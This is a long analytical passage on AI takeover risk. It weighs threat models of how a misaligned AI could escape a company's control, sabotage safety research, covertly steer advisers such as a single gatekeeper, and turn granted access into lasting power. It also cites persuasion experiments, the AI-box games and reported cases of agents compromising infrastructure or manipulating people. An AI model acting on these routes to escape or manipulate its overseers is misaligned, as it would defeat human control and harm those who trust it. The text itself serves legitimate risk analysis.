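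Even in a vulnerable world, a disaster needs a trigger, which could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, an error with no unintended goal behind it. In their example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 explained the word "distribute" when asked about a certain rare string of characters. Because nobody can rule out malfunctions for as long as a system is in use, they argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, even if researchers solve alignment, though they don't give a probability for this.

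The argument is stronger for power that people grant than for power that a system must acquire. An AI in control of weapons or a power grid could do terrible damage through a simple error. The strong adviser has to gain access four times in a row against active security. A random fault is very unlikely to produce such a sustained and skilful effort, so misalignment or deliberate misuse is a much more plausible trigger for a system with little granted access. If safeguards improve fast enough, the total risk over all future years can stay small even if the probability of disaster is never zero. Stix and colleagues hold out some hope that layers of testing, monitoring and restrictions could hold off the danger indefinitely.

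### Why risk rises with capability

Neither the toy model nor the state of vulnerability shows how much of the danger comes from each factor. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025) comes closer. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned. He gives three reasons why more capable AIs are riskier:

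- They are more likely to be badly misaligned, to the point of strategically deceiving their developers. Greenblatt expects them to do more of their reasoning in forms people cannot read, and to owe more of their skill to training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.
- People use them more and give them greater affordances, with less checking of their work, because this is productive.
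- They are better at gaining power and undermining human control.

In the toy model, the second reason raises *a*₀ and the third raises *c*. The first has no counterpart because it concerns a system's goals. The model also holds *a*₀ fixed while *c* grows, whereas Greenblatt expects the two to rise together. If people always granted access equal to a tenth of a system's capability, a system with capability 30 would score 90 and one with capability 32 would score just over 100. The second system would be critical without breaking any rule, even though its capability was well below the security level of 40.

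Greenblatt divides the third reason further. An AI might sabotage security or safety research while doing the job it was deployed for, or it might escape the company's control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which he thinks would require great capability even if the company had been reckless and escape had been easy. The toy model is therefore also flawed in applying the same *s* at every step, because a system might get out of a poorly secured company and then make no further progress against banks, governments and rival AIs.

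In the comments under *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, one reader asked how being given affordances differs from gaining power. Greenblatt replied that humans intentionally give the affordances, whereas the AI gains power in ways its makers don't want. The reader countered with the example of a capable middle manager under a passive chief executive. The manager always cooperates and solves problems without being asked, yet gains more and more power over the organisation. An AI in that position would raise its own *a*₀ without having to defeat security. Greenblatt's distinction is still useful, because security and monitoring can stop an AI from taking power but do little about power that humans give it. But the example shows that preventing unwanted seizures of power would not, by itself, keep AIs from becoming powerful.

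Greenblatt also puts numbers on the risk. He measures capability by how much AIs speed up the human labour that goes into AI research and development. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a "3x AI" as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, compared with having only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt estimates that a 3x AI would speed up overall progress by only about 1.6 times, and a 10x AI by about 3.2 times, because progress also depends on computing power.

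| Level of AI | Description | Unmitigated risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Feels about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, but much faster and more knowledgeable | 0.25% |
| 10x | Feels about as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company | 5% |
| Full automation of AI research | Humans no longer add substantial value | 25% |

Greenblatt calls these guesses very uncertain. A risk of 5% means that one would accept a 5% chance of takeover in place of all the misalignment risk from such AIs, including the risk of lesser disasters, so the percentages are not probabilities of takeover. The guesses assume that the company makes no specific effort against hidden misalignment, although it still does things that are useful for other reasons, and that the AIs have the properties and affordances Greenblatt considers most likely at each level.

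That last assumption limits what we can learn from the figures about capability and access. The guessed risk grows a hundredfold from the first level to the last, but all three of Greenblatt's reasons contribute to the increase, and he does not say how much each one adds. A 10x AI would presumably pose less than a 5% risk if confined to a few supervised tasks, and more if given unusually wide access. People could therefore accept the whole table whether they think the danger comes mainly from capability or from granted power.

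AI at the leading companies has probably reached the lower part of this scale. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in output (the square root of eight). Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, since some of the new code may be wordier or less useful. He estimates that doubling the overall pace of research would take an increase of about 3.5-fold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, METR had found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same findings that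 Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for a doubling due to AI. These figures put Anthropic's systems around or above the 3x level, and probably below 10x.

The present risk does not necessarily lie between 0.25% and 5%. The guesses exclude any effort to mitigate the risk, and OpenAI's pause in training shows that at least one company is making some. The affordances are also changing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that, by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Better models may explain much of that change, but people also had to decide to supervise them less closely.

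Greenblatt thinks AIs will probably become more than 5% likely to be seriously misaligned well before they have the capabilities and access to make the overall risk comparably large. He is less sure of this if AIs continue to reason in legible text, because serious misalignment might then become plausible only once they are already very capable and have wide access. In April 2026, Redwood Research published his estimate of about a 0.5% chance that the best AIs inside the companies were scheming against their developers in a moderately coherent way. He expected that chance to be several times higher by the end of the year.

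## Whether any useful output gives a capable system a route to power

In the toy model, a system with no access was safe but useless, and any other starting amount of access grew once capability exceeded security. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the real world works in much the same way. Their argument is about output channels, the paths by which what a system produces affects the world, and they apply it even to text that one person reads. They set it out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another online supplement to their book, and Yudkowsky's earlier list, *AGI Ruin*, contains much of the supporting material. The argument has four premises:

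1. A system that affects nothing is useless, so its makers will open some output channel.
2. People who act on superhuman advice carry out steps they don't understand, so the adviser in effect has hands.
3. A capable enough system can choose outputs that satisfy people and also serve its own ends.
4. Each gain in access makes the next one easier.

If all four are true, people cannot make a very capable, misaligned system safe by restricting what it can reach, unless they also give up the benefits of having it.

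### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make it harmless, but nobody could then use it to cure cancer. Developers want AI to change the world, so they have to let some output through, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that "you lose the safety in the process".

Few people would dispute the claim about the concrete, but the conclusion holds only if no channel can let the benefits through without the danger. A machine-checked proof comes close to being such a channel.

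Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. To be sure that the theorem is true, a reader has to trust the kernel and check that the theorem's statement means what it seems to mean. The reader does not have to trust the author or read the proof. If the kernel has no bugs, even a hostile superintelligence could not get a false theorem past it.

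AI systems produced important proofs of this kind in 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version existed the next day. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses another AI result with a Lean proof, which refuted the hypothesis that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many claims that other problems are hard had depended on that hypothesis, so the refutation mattered to people who had no reason to trust the AI that produced it.

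People could narrow this channel further by choosing the theorems themselves, running the kernel on a separate machine, and letting anyone see only "valid" or "not valid" at a fixed time. Since the system cannot make a false theorem pass, its only choice would be whether to supply a proof. Over ten theorems, it could select among at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) patterns of answers, which amounts to ten bits, while a single page of prose can carry thousands. *AGI Ruin* claims that a powerful enough system could make its way to overwhelming power, but it specifies a "medium-bandwidth channel", which would carry far more information than ten yes-or-no answers.

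The drawback is that people would learn much less. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true. Within days of the 3-SAT result, researchers had posted simpler proofs. Finding them would have been much harder if the researchers had seen only the word "valid".

Yudkowsky gives a different reply, which depends on a higher standard of usefulness. He thinks the first developers of powerful AI need it to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. If they only restricted their own AI to safe tasks, a less careful company could still cause the disaster six months later. He also thinks no output is both pivotal and simple enough for humans to check before using it.

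He is surely right that a proof about waves would not stop a rival company. But the claim about the concrete has now become a claim that safe outputs are too weak to win a race. That claim would be much less persuasive if governments or companies found another way to slow the race down. If others held back, checked proofs could be both useful and very nearly safe.

### How far checking reaches

Mathematics is unusual because people can write down exactly what counts as success. Cryptography comes close, but two results from July 2026 show how quickly checking becomes harder. Anthropic describes both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

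The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes let a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview worked on the attack as a group of agents in a sandbox, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One agent dismissed the crucial idea too early, but a second found a way to make it work. A researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography gave mostly managerial advice.

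After about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs, Mythos produced an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released code for the attack, so others can check whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

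The second attack is on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But the attacker would first need the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it, and people had to check the reasoning instead. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

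So even within one field, how well people can check a result depends on whether they have a test that works regardless of who produced it. They lack such a test for many of the things they want from AI. Nobody can define drug safety in a line of code, and a clinical trial finds only the harms that appear while participants are being monitored. Yudkowsky and Soares compare inspecting a superintelligence's invention to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien civilization with a strong incentive to trick its inspectors. Their comparison fits a new drug or a new kind of factory much better than a theorem.

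A correct result can also be dangerous. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a national standard, withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an attack on it. Mythos had produced the attack as a written result, without logging in to anything or operating any machinery outside its sandbox. The result led to the withdrawal because people believed it. The outcome was good, since nobody had deployed HAWK and Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. If the scheme had been in everyday use, an equally checkable attack would have given everyone who read it a way to attack the systems that relied on the scheme.

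However, the designers did not strictly need the details. If they had generated random HAWK-256 keys and Mythos had recovered them, they would have known that the scheme was weaker than they had thought. A narrow channel can therefore be useful outside pure mathematics, at least for finding out that something is broken, though it is much less useful for learning how to build a replacement.

### The adviser's hands

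Yudkowsky and Soares next imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to get miraculous new technology. Alice would almost certainly have to do many things she did not fully understand, because the goal is to build what no human could build alone. The AI would then be able to act in the physical world through her.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this argument does not depend on a clever AI being able to persuade even the most paranoid gatekeeper to do whatever it wants, though people often misread it that way. They think it probably could, but a suspicious Alice who would never let the AI out is still building what it designs, because that is her job. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares her position to that of someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. Nothing in the design is hidden, but the reader can't tell why cold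 air comes out because they don't know the physics.

Alice could refuse to do anything until she understood it. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, did something like this with the AES attack. They spent several hundred hours learning enough to check it, and came to understand a result that no human had found. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that if humans can fully understand an AI's plans in a field beforehand, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field, because following an idea is often far easier than having it.

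Understanding a week of the model's work took nearly two months of human labour, though, counting both researchers. Anthropic expects that people may become the bottleneck as models produce more research. If Alice insisted on following everything, she would give up a growing share of what the AI could offer, but working faster would mean taking more on trust. A system far more capable than Mythos might give explanations that require years of study, and the AES case doesn't show that she could keep up with it.

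Alice might instead filter the suggestions, using her own judgment to reject those that seem wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how well experts do this when no answer is clearly right. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyzed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. Four decisions during the analysis each had two defensible options. A coin flip, which the specialists did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

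They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, more than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The coin also set the agent's preference for the final recommendation. Its effect there was smaller (17 percentage points) and could have been due to chance. But one could predict 82% of the recommendations from just the coin flips on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

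An agent with its own agenda could have steered these specialists without lying, by choosing which honest case to make. But every option in the experiment was reasonable, so the specialists had little reason to resist. The experiment shows that experts are easily swayed between acceptable options, but leaves open whether they would have accepted a bad one.

### Outputs that serve two purposes

The help Alice gets from the AI is dangerous only if the AI has goals of its own and can advance them through outputs she accepts. The first condition is a matter of the AI's propensities, and the second depends partly on how much freedom Alice's standards leave it. A request for a proof of a given theorem leaves almost none, while a request for a research plan leaves a lot.

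A useful output chosen at random would probably not help an AI gain power. But a system that can search through millions of acceptable research plans needs to find only one that would, and according to *AGI Ruin*, people will be unable to foresee all the consequences of the plan it picks. No experiment can yet show how often such a plan exists. Researchers have much more evidence about persuasion, which is a simpler way for a useful output to also help an AI gain power.

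Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this in 2002 with his AI-box experiment. He played an AI confined to a text channel, and another person played a gatekeeper who had resolved not to release it. They talked for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could always refuse. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed, and both let him out. In a 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, he mentions three later games, for stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing.

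His record is therefore three wins in five games, but only one in three when the gatekeepers had real money at risk. Nobody outside the games knows what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost, because the rules forbid either player to reveal the conversation. The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the first two games also favour the AI in some ways. The gatekeeper must keep talking, has sole power over the release, and must accept the AI player's word on any test result, so a claimed cancer cure counts as real within the game. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

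Other people have played too. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and found Yudkowsky's rules so unsatisfactory that he wrote his own. The games show that a person can sometimes talk another person out of a firm resolution in a few hours, but they do not show how often this would happen with trained staff, and they could not show what a superintelligence would add. The AI's task in the games is also harder than the argument requires, since a gatekeeper who only accepted a dangerous blueprint would not have lost.

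### What persuasion experiments have measured

Much better evidence now comes from real AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted them.

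| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human did better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking to professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

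The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Even with this narrower output channel, the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

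People also could not protect themselves by noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Developers might therefore try to limit a system to true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but they became far worse at raising it when instructed to give only accurate information.

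That instruction works only on a model that follows it, and a misaligned model might not. True statements can also be very persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade anyone. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points, not detectably less than when the AI was trying to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either. The facts moved people towards the truth in this case, but an AI that can choose which true facts to present can still partly steer what its reader concludes, as the coin-flip experiment showed.

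### Open argument and hidden influence

People in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument. A misaligned adviser would more likely try to influence people while appearing to do something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

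Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to argue about politics.

The result is reassuring about chatbots and elections, but less so about Alice. The hidden persuader had to wait for its subject to come up, and people asking for recipes have little reason to discuss economic policy. Alice, however, consults her AI about the matter it might try to influence. An experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues is closer to her situation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 233 people considered everyday decisions,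 such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, and then asked an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option.

The misaligned advisers multiplied people's odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet between 79% and 87% of people in the financial scenarios called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest adviser. Hidden influence seems to work much better on someone who has asked for advice than on someone who has not, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. A person choosing a fitness tracker may know little about the options and care less about the choice than about her politics.

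Several writers doubt that these laboratory results hold outside the lab. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these systems, but finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in real-world use. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, places AI between a median person and a median professional at persuasion, broadly defined, and notes that the donations were fractions of a pound.

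These are good reasons to doubt that today's AI could persuade a whole country, and they suggest that people with more at stake might be harder to persuade. But Simon's point about attention doesn't protect Alice, because her employer pays her to read what the AI writes.

### From influence to access

Influencing a reader does not by itself give a system more access. Someone has to change the system's situation, for example by giving it more computing power or a wider channel. The HAWK attack had a large effect on cryptographers, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Mythos had more access afterwards. A system can therefore have considerable influence through its outputs without that influence compounding.

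*AGI Ruin* assumes that a sufficiently capable system would use its influence to strengthen itself until it no longer needed human infrastructure. Influence could plausibly compound to some extent, since a person who has granted one request can often grant another, and money can pay for further help. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a test that summer in which a model went beyond its task and tried to manipulate an outside person into helping it. A separate dispute is whether a system could turn such gains into overwhelming power without laboratories, factories and allies.

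Influence gained through conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after they had talked about politics with an AI, its effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An AI that tried to build a following through single conversations would keep losing most of it.

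Access, however, remains after the belief that led someone to grant it has faded. If an employee shares a password and later regrets it, the system keeps the access until somebody notices and changes the password. The danger therefore lies less in gradual changes of opinion than in moments when one person's agreement gives a system something it can keep.

Developers can arrange to have fewer such moments. In Yudkowsky's game, one gatekeeper alone decided whether to release the AI, and he listed a committee of gatekeepers only as a variant for others to try. Suppose an AI could persuade each gatekeeper 60% of the time, Yudkowsky's own success rate over five games. If five gatekeepers all had to agree and each decided independently, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because an argument that convinced one would probably appeal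 to the others. The committee would be safer if its members had different training, talked to the AI separately and could not tell it what the others had said.

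## Whether intelligence becomes power without resources and institutions

An AI that has persuaded a gatekeeper to give it a login or a bank account is still far from controlling the world. Many arguments for catastrophic risk assume that enough capability would let it gain that control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the standard argument in order to criticize it, gives two versions of this assumption. In the first, superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly through extraordinary skill at strategy or at designing technology. In the second, it might gradually come to control the future because it gathers power and resources more easily than people do. Several writers doubt both versions because they think power depends mostly on things outside the AI.

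### Capability and power

The best-known statement of this doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They prefer to focus on power rather than intelligence, where power is the ability to change one's environment. A system's capability contributes to its power, as do its money, its permissions and the people who cooperate with it.

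On this view, an AI disaster takes two steps. Greater capability first gives a system greater power, and the powerful system then escapes human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they work on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step with ordinary safeguards. *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. These safeguards limit a system's power without making the model less capable.

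*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis, arguing that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI that rewrites its own code may become a better programmer, but this will not give it ownership of a power station or a seat on a court. The guide also argues that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

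But a more capable AI can overcome some limits that lie outside it. A law that requires two signatures on a payment stays in force however good AI becomes at mathematics, but the software that checks the signatures becomes easier to bypass as AI gets better at finding flaws in code. Much of least privilege consists of such software, as did the research infrastructure that OpenAI's agents compromised in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much more convincing about laws, contracts and physical assets than about computer security, and a system that defeats computer security may also gain access to some of those assets.

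### Tools and culture

Much of the evidence that power comes from something other than the brain is historical. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, and owe their far greater power to knowledge and tools. David Chapman goes further in *Better without AI* (2023), arguing that for most of their history humans were no more powerful than other apes. Our species is about 300,000 years old and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people lived by foraging for roughly 96% of that time. This long delay is hard to explain if a human brain is enough to dominate the planet.

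The delay was real, but Chapman overstates the case somewhat. Long before farming, people controlled fire and crossed open sea to reach Australia, things no other ape has done.

One reply is that people invented the tools, so the power still came from intelligence, though slowly. The online essay *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy* argues that a child is intelligent before she controls a power grid, but that over long enough periods intelligence tends to show up as control of more resources. Humans took so long to accumulate them because each generation had to relearn what the last one knew, and for most of that time nobody could write. A language model starts with a large share of everything people have ever written, so the 290,000 years before farming are very weak evidence of how long an AI would need.

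An AI does not inherit the physical part of culture, such as factories and mines, or the skills that nobody has put into words. A modern engineer stranded in the Stone Age could not make a computer chip, however much she remembered. But AI exists in a world that already has factories, and their owners will take orders from a paying customer. Whether an AI could get access to the factories by paying, borrowing or stealing depends on money and institutions.

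*AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, argues that there is no reason to think people are close to the best possible forecasters, because human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where survival did not depend on winning forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the *Guide* that he compares AI with an unaided human brain. They count the tools people use as part of human ability, and AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more able.

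That reply works only while the person adds something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers are far better than people at chess. A grandmaster who overruled a modern chess program would mostly make its play worse. If running a company or planning a military campaign turns out to be like chess, better AI will not raise the people who use it to its own level. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like that. This may be their most important disagreement with Alexander, and the history of toolmaking can't settle it, because no earlier tool could do the toolmaker's thinking.

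### Authority, copies and money

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, actually describes power. By that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive and Stalin the most intelligent who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, then in his view the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world.

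Patel thinks that games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about how intelligence relates to power, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that power comes largely from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and it gives its president great authority. Patel grants that an AI could have a politician's drives and skills. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at coding has rarely led to high office.

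Patel's evidence about individuals is weaker than it looks, because people differ from one another much less than AI might differ from people. Suppose intelligence and power had a correlation of 0.8 across both humans and much smarter machines, and humans covered only a tenth of that spread. If the relationship were linear with even scatter, the correlation among humans alone would be about 0.13, and someone who studied only humans would conclude that intelligence hardly mattered. The 0.8 is invented, and the true figure for machines could be low, but a weak correlation among people doesn't show whether it is. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay that otherwise shares Patel's doubts, adds that charisma also has cognitive aspects, so politicians may be smarter than they seem.

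Patel's evidence about groups is better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many inventors like him built a global empire. Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone in ordinary capitalist ways, and that no single AI will simply outthink the rest of the world. One of his readers answered that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share its memories with the copies. It could staff an organization without recruiting anybody, and the copies might trust one another more than human colleagues do.

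Copies of an AI model can coordinate with one another, but this doesn't give them legitimacy. Ten thousand copies could run a ministry very efficiently, but no judge would enforce its orders unless people had accepted it as a ministry. The copies also need computers to run on, which somebody owns. An AI could get around its lack of legitimacy by working through people who already hold office, and it could hack or rent the computers.

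Money is probably the easiest resource for an AI to obtain. A good programmer can earn it without meeting anyone, and an AI could use it to hire people to sign leases or carry boxes. But an AI trying to grow rich has to deal with banks that ask for identification and customers who might ask who they are paying. It also competes with many other AIs, some about as good, which would drive down the price of its work. Wealth alone would not give it command of an army, either. These obstacles should slow an AI down and give people more chances to notice it, but each depends on somebody paying attention.

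Patel's scenario is also less comforting than his title. If automated firms outcompete all the others, AI systems will run much of the economy. They would have gained that power through contracts and sales, without escaping or conspiring, and people might still find it very hard to take back.

### Prediction and experiment

Some obstacles would remain even for an AI with plenty of money and allies. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, a forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Better analysis of the measurements helps up to a point, but it cannot replace measurements that nobody took. Politics may have a similar limit. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the best human forecasters of world events are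 already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that would remain whatever method one applied to the available data.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) briefly considers whether AI could break limits of this kind and finds it unlikely. It suggests that a very intelligent AI would more likely find unexpected ways to undermine the assumptions people build on those limits. For example, an attacker who cannot break a cipher can steal the key instead.

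A takeover would not require perfect prediction either. Generals have won wars with terrible forecasts by watching what happened and adjusting. An AI that reacts within seconds doesn't need to predict as far ahead as opponents who meet once a week. Chaos also hampers the defenders, who have to guess what the AI will do. The argument from chaos seems to me good against an AI that plans everything in advance from a sealed room, but poor against one that can keep observing.

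Physical experiments impose a different kind of delay. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A project that needs ten month-long experiments, each depending on the one before, will take ten months however fast the experimenter thinks. This counts heavily against scenarios like Yudkowsky's nanosystem, in which an AI needs a technology that nobody has built. It offers much less protection against an AI that uses existing technology, because an AI can test a cyberattack in seconds and people have already tested the world's weapons.

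### Whether people would lose what AI gains

Even if AI systems acquired a great deal of power, that would not by definition mean people had lost theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) assumes that AI gains power and asks how this would affect humans. Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and her patients gain some as well. But if she gained illegitimate power over her patients, they would necessarily lose by it.

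The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power, such as money, helps with almost any goal. Bales points out that this is a claim about power-to. Moving straight from it to human disempowerment changes the meaning of "power", so that conclusion needs a further argument, and he offers some candidates. An AI might want control over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It might also take resources that people need, either by theft or because there are not enough for everyone.

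Bales describes three forms that disempowerment could take:

- Domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation, in which people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build a good life.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Permanent disenfranchisement would be a loss of human control even if daily life stayed pleasant. How likely it is depends partly on the AI's goal. A trading system designed to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might benefit from controlling civilization, while one whose goal is to advise on a single purchase within the next minute would not.

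Bales adds that an AI has a motive to control people only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. If it is too weak, it cannot control them, and if it is strong enough, it neither needs their labour nor fears their resistance. He considers it an open question whether the zone exists. An AI too strong to fall within the zone is not obviously safe, though, since it might still want the land and energy people live on.

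The second is that trade may serve an AI better than force. War damages even the winner, and in a world with several powerful AIs, people could side with some against others. This protects people as long as they have something to trade or can still do serious damage in a fight, and a very capable AI would make both less likely. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, for which the case is still speculative.

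Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, expects people to lose power even if no one uses force against them. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. They would be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise meaningfully, and competition would push their owners to delegate more and more. For example, an AI that works 50 times as fast as its director does a year's work in about a week. If they meet once a month, the director has about four years of decisions to review each time.

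In Bales's terms, such a company would gain power-to while its director lost power over the company. Least privilege would prevent this, but only if the company kept its AI's access narrow while competitors gave their AIs more. Aguirre reaches a different conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor, but all three think the outcome depends on what people hand over. Aguirre does not believe that people racing one another will hold back, and he doubts that holding back would work for long against a superintelligence.

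### What the advances of 2026 have changed

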